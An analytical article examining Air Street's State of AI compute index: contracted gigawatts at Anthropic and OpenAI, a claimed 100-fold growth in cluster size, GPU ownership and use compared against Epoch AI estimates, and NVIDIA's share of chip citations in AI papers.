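Anthropic's counted total more than doubled in three months, though the compute it had under contract probably grew by less. Only the AMD deal, for up to 2 gigawatts, clearly dates from after the July count. The Colossus 1 lease was older, and Air Street had warned in July that it wasn't fully charting Anthropic's AWS and Google commitments because the companies had only partly disclosed them in gigawatts. All of OpenAI's increase came from deals signed in January and February.

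Some of the capacity counted as "contracted" may not be binding. About 8 of Anthropic's 13.3 gigawatts are worded as "up to", so Anthropic could take much less without breaking its agreement. OpenAI's NVIDIA figure is worded as a minimum, but it comes from a letter of intent, which describes what the two parties plan to do and usually doesn't oblige them to do it. OpenAI's Broadcom figure comes from a term sheet, which is normally also a preliminary document. Together, the NVIDIA and Broadcom figures make up 20 of OpenAI's 28.75 gigawatts.

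The totals could also be too low. They leave out deals stated only in dollars, such as OpenAI's $250 billion agreement with Microsoft, and a planned 8-gigawatt campus in Ohio, because the sources don't show whether it is part of the NVIDIA commitment. An Oracle deal of about 4.5 gigawatts is in the source list but not in the total, perhaps for the same reason.

OpenAI uses much less computing capacity than its listed deals would provide. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, the company used 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. Its listed deals come to 15 times the 2025 figure. A gap is normal while companies are building, but it is usually narrower. CoreWeave, for example, had 1.5 gigawatts of active power in mid-2026 and 4.2 under contract by August, according to *State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026).

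### The claim of 100-fold growth

According to TBPN Digest's summary of an October 2025 interview, *Nathan Benaich on the State of AI* (2025), Benaich told the online technology talk show TBPN that the index, which tracks documented cluster sizes at major companies, had grown about 100-fold in three years. The summary gives no start or end point for this growth. The figure is also missing from the web summary of his annual report, *State of AI Report 2025* (Benaich, 2025), which he had published eight days before the interview.

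Growth of 100-fold in three years means multiplying by about 4.6 every year. Several comparisons could be behind it:

| Comparison | Start | End | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs in one large cluster | Meta's Research SuperCluster, 16,000 | Colossus 1, 230,000 | 14-fold |
| The same clusters in H100-equivalents | 5,045 | 276,000 | 55-fold |
| All deployed GPUs in the index | A100 total, 41,208 | July 2026 total, 622,264 | 15-fold |
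| Deployed GPUs against a plan | A100 total, 41,208 | Stargate, 4 million | 97-fold |

The number of deployed GPUs grew far less than 100-fold, even when the count extends to nine months after the interview. The A100 total is only a stand-in for the 2022 total, since Air Street's list of holders has changed, but 100-fold growth would require a starting total of about 6,200 GPUs, less than half of Meta's cluster at its full size.

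The claim is closer to correct if it refers to computing power. Colossus 1 would be 100 times as powerful as a cluster of about 8,750 A100s, so the claim could hold if Benaich started from a cluster of that size, or from Meta's cluster before it was complete. That would still be unusually fast growth. At the growth rates in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, leading clusters would become only about 16 times as powerful over three years, with about four times as many chips.

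The last row of the table comes closest, but it compares chips in use with planned chips. Air Street Press' *The State of AI 2025* (2025) described Stargate, the data-centre programme led by OpenAI, as a 10-gigawatt cluster with 4 million chips, but most of it was still only planned at the time.

The summary may also have confused two measures. In its list of key points, TBPN Digest says that "compute requirements", rather than cluster sizes, grew 100-fold. The computing used to train notable AI models has grown four- to fivefold a year, or 64- to 125-fold in three years, so Benaich's figure would be about right for training. It would be right for documented clusters only if the comparison started with a small cluster and measured performance, or ended with a cluster that nobody had built.

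## What the index shows about compute concentration

Air Street has used its cluster counts mainly to compare companies with governments. On their 2022 slide, Benaich and Hogarth wrote that companies "build bigger than national supercomputers". In July 2026, Air Street Press described private fleets as "estimated, harder to observe, and much larger" than national ones. It acknowledged that Europe has some powerful machines, including JUPITER in Germany and Isambard-AI in Britain, but wrote that national programmes mostly don't match the largest private clusters.

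Few outside uses of the index have turned up, and none is a policy paper, a competition inquiry or an academic study. beSpacific reprinted Air Street's description of the index but none of its figures. The Voronoi chart of H100 owners uses numbers from the annual State of AI Report. Benaich cited the index in his TBPN interview as evidence of growth, not of concentration.

The 2022 claim is about the largest machines, and the October 2026 lists support it. Meta's Research SuperCluster has 16% more A100s than Italy's Leonardo, the largest national machine on the A100 chart. Colossus 1 has 8.5 times as many Hopper GPUs as JUPITER. Any private cluster Air Street missed could only widen these gaps.

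The index omits at least one public machine that could narrow these gaps. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, uses AMD chips, so it isn't in the index. In March 2025 it had 22% of the computing power of Colossus 1, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which makes the real gap about 4.5-fold, still a large one. Claims about shares are much harder to support, because they depend on every missing cluster.

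### Who owns the GPUs on the charts

The Hopper chart looks extremely concentrated. These are the deployed GPUs on State of AI Report's October 2026 list:

| Holder | Deployed Hopper GPUs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI (Colossus 1) | 200,000 | 41.2% |
| Tesla (Cortex) | About 66,000 | 13.6% |
| Meta (two clusters) | 49,152 | 10.1% |
| CoreWeave (one cluster) | 42,000 | 8.7% |
| Voltage Park | 24,000 | 4.9% |
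| National facilities | 62,912 | 13.0% |
| Other companies | 40,920 | 8.4% |
| Total | 484,984 | 100% |

The top five hold 78.6%. Elon Musk runs both SpaceXAI and Tesla, which together hold 55%. The "other companies" row includes Gefion, a Danish machine whose operator is owned mostly by the Novo Nordisk Foundation, with a state fund holding 15%. Counting Gefion as a national facility would raise the national share only to 13.3%.

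Across all four charts, SpaceXAI has 780,000 of about 1.24 million deployed GPUs, or 63%. Its share is 49% if Colossus 2 has only the 220,000 GPUs listed in SpaceX's prospectus.

None of these percentages is a good estimate of anyone's share of the world's GPUs. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* cites public estimates that NVIDIA shipped about 2.5 million H100s in 2023 and 2024, and says the number could be as high as 4.5 million. Even with the lower number, the whole Hopper chart covers less than a fifth of those GPUs, and NVIDIA kept selling Hopper chips after 2024. By that count, Colossus 1 would have at most 8% instead of 41%, and the national facilities on the chart about 2.5% instead of 13%.

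Some of the missing GPUs are at companies already on the chart. According to Epoch AI, Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s in late 2024, and it may have merged its two clusters on the chart into this one. If so, replacing the chart's figure for Meta with 100,000 would move two measures of concentration in opposite directions, lowering Colossus 1's share to 37% and raising the top five's to 81%.

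On the A100 chart, by contrast, national facilities have 25,784 of the 43,784 GPUs, or 59%, and Meta and SoftBank are the only companies listed. This doesn't show that governments owned most A100s, because the chart omits the A100 clusters that Tesla, Stability AI and Hugging Face had in 2023, and other owners never published a number. Adding fewer than 8,000 private A100s to the chart would be enough to end the national majority.

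Public facilities nearly always publish their GPU counts and companies often don't, so the missing private fleets inflate the national share on both charts. They also inflate the share of any company that does publish, which is why SpaceXAI has 63% of the index's deployed total.

### Owners the charts miss

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* is the closest independent check on the split between companies and governments. Pilz, Rahman and colleagues ran automated Google searches for each 12-day window from 2019 to early 2025, used a language model to extract cluster names and chip counts, and verified the candidates by hand. They added machines from the Top500, a public ranking of supercomputers, and from other datasets. Their ownership analysis covers 470 systems with chips from several manufacturers and weights each system by its performance.

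"Trends in AI Supercomputers" found that companies' share of computing power grew from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the public share fell from about 60% to 15%. The rest belonged to public-private partnerships. The leading private systems became 2.7 times as powerful each year, compared with 1.9 times for the leading public ones. The United States had about 75% of the total computing power and China about 15%.

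The public share of 15% is close to the 13% on Air Street's Hopper chart, but the two figures aren't really independent, because both projects depend on what owners publish. Both are therefore likely to find a larger proportion of public machines than of private ones. Pilz, Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated the shift to private ownership for this reason.

The error could be large because the dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's capacity. If it included every public machine, the public share of the world total would be 1.5–3%, which fits the 2.5% estimate for Hopper GPUs above. The dataset surely misses some public machines, so the true share is probably higher, but 15% looks more like an upper limit than a best estimate.

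Coverage also varies greatly between companies. The dataset includes 43% of Meta's computing power, 20% of Microsoft's, 10% of Amazon's and none of Apple's. Pilz, Rahman and colleagues therefore chose not to analyse individual companies' shares. Readers can easily compare companies using Air Street's bars, but the data behind them have the same problem.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* uses a newer and better method to estimate ownership. It starts with estimates of how many chips each manufacturer has sold and divides them among buyers, using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. This method can include a fleet that its owner has never announced. It covers TPUs, Trainium and Huawei's chips as well as GPUs, and like Air Street, it credits rented computing power to the cloud company rather than the tenant.

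Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. On Air Street's Hopper chart, the same five companies have only 63,552 GPUs, or 13% of the chart's total, and all of them belong to Meta and Microsoft. National facilities have almost exactly as many.

Part of the difference comes from what each project counts. The index excludes TPUs, for example, and Google owns more computing power in TPUs than in GPUs. But Epoch AI estimates that Google owned NVIDIA chips equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s at the end of 2025, roughly as many as all the deployed GPUs in the index.

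Epoch AI put SpaceXAI's two Colossus sites at about 1.4 million H100-equivalents in September 2026. This implies about 440,000 Blackwell GPUs at Colossus 2, between the prospectus figure and Musk's 550,000. But the world's AI chips already came to about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so SpaceXAI owns no more than about 7% of the total. The index correctly shows that AI computing power has few owners, but it mostly misidentifies who they are.

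### Who uses the computing power

Ownership doesn't settle who can train or run the most capable models. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimated how much computing power five leading developers used at the end of 2025 for research, training and running their models:

| Developer | H100-equivalents, median estimate | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
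| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The five companies' order by compute use is almost the reverse of what the index implies. OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all their hardware, have no bars on the GPU charts. SpaceXAI, by far the largest owner in the index, was probably the smallest user of the five. It has since leased out Colossus 1 and agreed to rent another 110,000 GPUs to Google from October 2026, so its own lab has less compute than its bars suggest.

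The evidence is best for OpenAI, because Epoch AI could convert the company's disclosed 1.9 gigawatts into H100-equivalents using the mix of chips that NVIDIA had sold. As a check, Epoch AI also made an estimate from OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion in cloud computing spending, and got 1.64 million H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic relies on a memo OpenAI wrote for its investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. A competitor might well understate that figure, so Epoch AI allowed for a larger error. For Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, Epoch AI had to guess how the parent companies divide their chips between these labs and other work, such as choosing which adverts to show. It assumed that each lab gets roughly half, with a wide margin either way.

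Use seems to be less concentrated than ownership. The median estimates for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives 16 million as a reasonable figure for how many of the 20 million sold by the end of 2025 were running. The five developers would then have used about 38% of running capacity. If chips take six months to install instead of three, only about 12 million were running and the share was about half. OpenAI alone used 10–15%, while Google as a company owned about a quarter of all the chips sold.

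This could change quickly. OpenAI has been quadrupling its computing power every year, while the world total has been tripling. In a simple illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined share of 20% and both keep growing at OpenAI's rate, which gives them 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Epoch AI doesn't present this as a forecast, since chip production might not keep up and other developers are growing too. The index's GPU charts would show none of this shift if the two companies kept renting.

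### Who makes the chips

Air Street compares NVIDIA with its competitors by the number of AI papers that use their chips. Zeta Alpha produces these counts by searching its index of AI papers for the name of each chip. In the 2022 version, Zeta Alpha filtered out documentation from GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers share code and models, because including it would have inflated the counts.

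Figures for the current year are partly forecasts. Zeta Alpha counts the papers published so far, and Air Street adds what it describes as a volume-adjusted prediction for the remaining months. Neither firm has published the formula. A simple one would divide the count so far by the share of a year's papers that normally appear by that date. If 40% usually came out by 1 June, for example, a count of 18,000 on that date would give a full-year projection of 45,000.

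| Chips | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (projected from 1 June) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | 44,389 | About 40,320 | 44,715 |
| Google TPU | 1,702 | Not given | Down 7% |
| Apple | 604 | 741 | 998 |
| AMD | 264 | 251 | 472 |
| Huawei Ascend | 87 | 137 | 213 |
| Six start-ups | 586 | Not given | 655 |
| All tracked chips | Nearly 49,000 | About 44,570 | 49,339 |

The two approximate figures for 2025 come from dividing the 2026 projections by the growth rates that Air Street Press gave with them. By this measure, NVIDIA's share peaked at 94% in 2023, fell to 91% in 2024 and 90.5% in 2025, and is projected to be 90.6% in 2026.

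NVIDIA accounted for 91% of the chip uses that Zeta Alpha counted in AI papers in 2024. The count excludes papers that don't name a chip and may include a paper more than once if it names several. The Air Street Press headline, "91% of AI papers used NVIDIA in 2024", therefore doesn't quite describe what Zeta Alpha measured.

The index may count a paper more than once if it uses several kinds of NVIDIA chip, which could overstate NVIDIA's share. Air Street Press describes NVIDIA's 2024 figure as a sum covering ten kinds of chip and doesn't say whether it removed duplicates. By 2026 it was calling the totals "chip-citation counts" instead of papers, which suggests that it may not have removed them. Suppose 90 papers use NVIDIA chips and 10 use TPUs. If 30 of the NVIDIA papers use both an A100 and an H100, adding the counts for each chip gives NVIDIA 120 uses out of 130, or 92%, although only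 90% of the papers used its chips.

NVIDIA's 2024 share also depends on which competitors are counted, and would be 93% if the total included only the companies in the table. The 1,200 or so excluded uses are probably mostly of ASICs (chips designed for a single task) and FPGAs (chips that buyers can reconfigure).

The fall in NVIDIA's share from 94% to 91% may not be real either. Air Street Press reported that TPU use grew by almost 1,000% in 2024, to 1,702 papers. That implies about 160 papers in 2023, fewer than the 257 that Zeta Alpha projected for 2022. A drop followed by a tenfold jump suggests that the search changed rather than researchers' habits, though Air Street doesn't mention changing it. Without the jump, NVIDIA's share in 2024 would still have been about 94%.

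Air Street's projections have been good for the large categories and poor for the small ones. In June 2025, Air Street Press projected 43,300 uses for the year, including 38,735 of NVIDIA chips. The final total was 3% higher and the NVIDIA count 4% higher, and the projection of NVIDIA's share was off by only one percentage point. But Air Street also expected AMD's count to almost double, and it fell by 5%. Air Street again projects that AMD's count will almost double in 2026, so it is worth waiting for the final count before concluding that AMD is catching up.

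### Papers as a leading indicator

In 2022, Zeta Alpha supported the claim that researchers' choices predict industry's by alluding to TensorFlow, Google's software for building AI models. Many researchers had abandoned it for a competitor, PyTorch. The argument is plausible for software because anyone can download a new program, but a researcher who wants a new data-centre GPU usually has to wait until somebody buys a cluster of them.

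The index's data suggest that chip citations in papers lag behind cluster construction. The A100 is still the most cited chip in the 2026 projection, with 15,327 uses against 9,823 for the H100 and H200, although Hopper GPUs outnumber A100s 11 to one in the cluster counts. Air Street Press attributes the rise in Hopper citations to the 2024 and 2025 build-out, which it says is now showing up in papers.

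A paper also counts the same whether its authors used one chip or 10,000. The RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming PCs, accounts for 6,557 of NVIDIA's uses in the 2026 projection, seven times as many as the Blackwell family. Apple is ahead of AMD because many researchers run models on their Macs.

The few papers that use AMD chips are more often about language models, which need a lot of computing power, than papers overall. In the June 2025 topic data, the share of papers about language models was 43 percentage points higher among those using AMD's MI300 than among all papers. That figure may be based on very few papers, since Air Street included any combination of chip and topic with at least three.

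Air Street acknowledges that the counts also miss much of the industry, because large developers keep more of their best research private and authors who use a model through a paid online service often don't name the chips it runs on. Air Street Press cites TPUs, whose count is falling even though Google depends on them for its most advanced models.

The counts for start-ups are also weak evidence that anyone else has adopted their chips. In 2025 Air Street Press noted that almost all the papers using the start-ups' chips had authors from the companies that made them. The six start-ups make up only 1.3% of the 2026 projection. The most cited of them, Groq, no longer competes with NVIDIA, which acquired it in December 2025, according to Air Street Press.

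Chip sales give a better picture of who supplies the industry. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA had sold more than 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about two-thirds of the world total. Google's TPUs made up almost a fifth, compared with 3.5% of the chip uses that Zeta Alpha counted in 2024.
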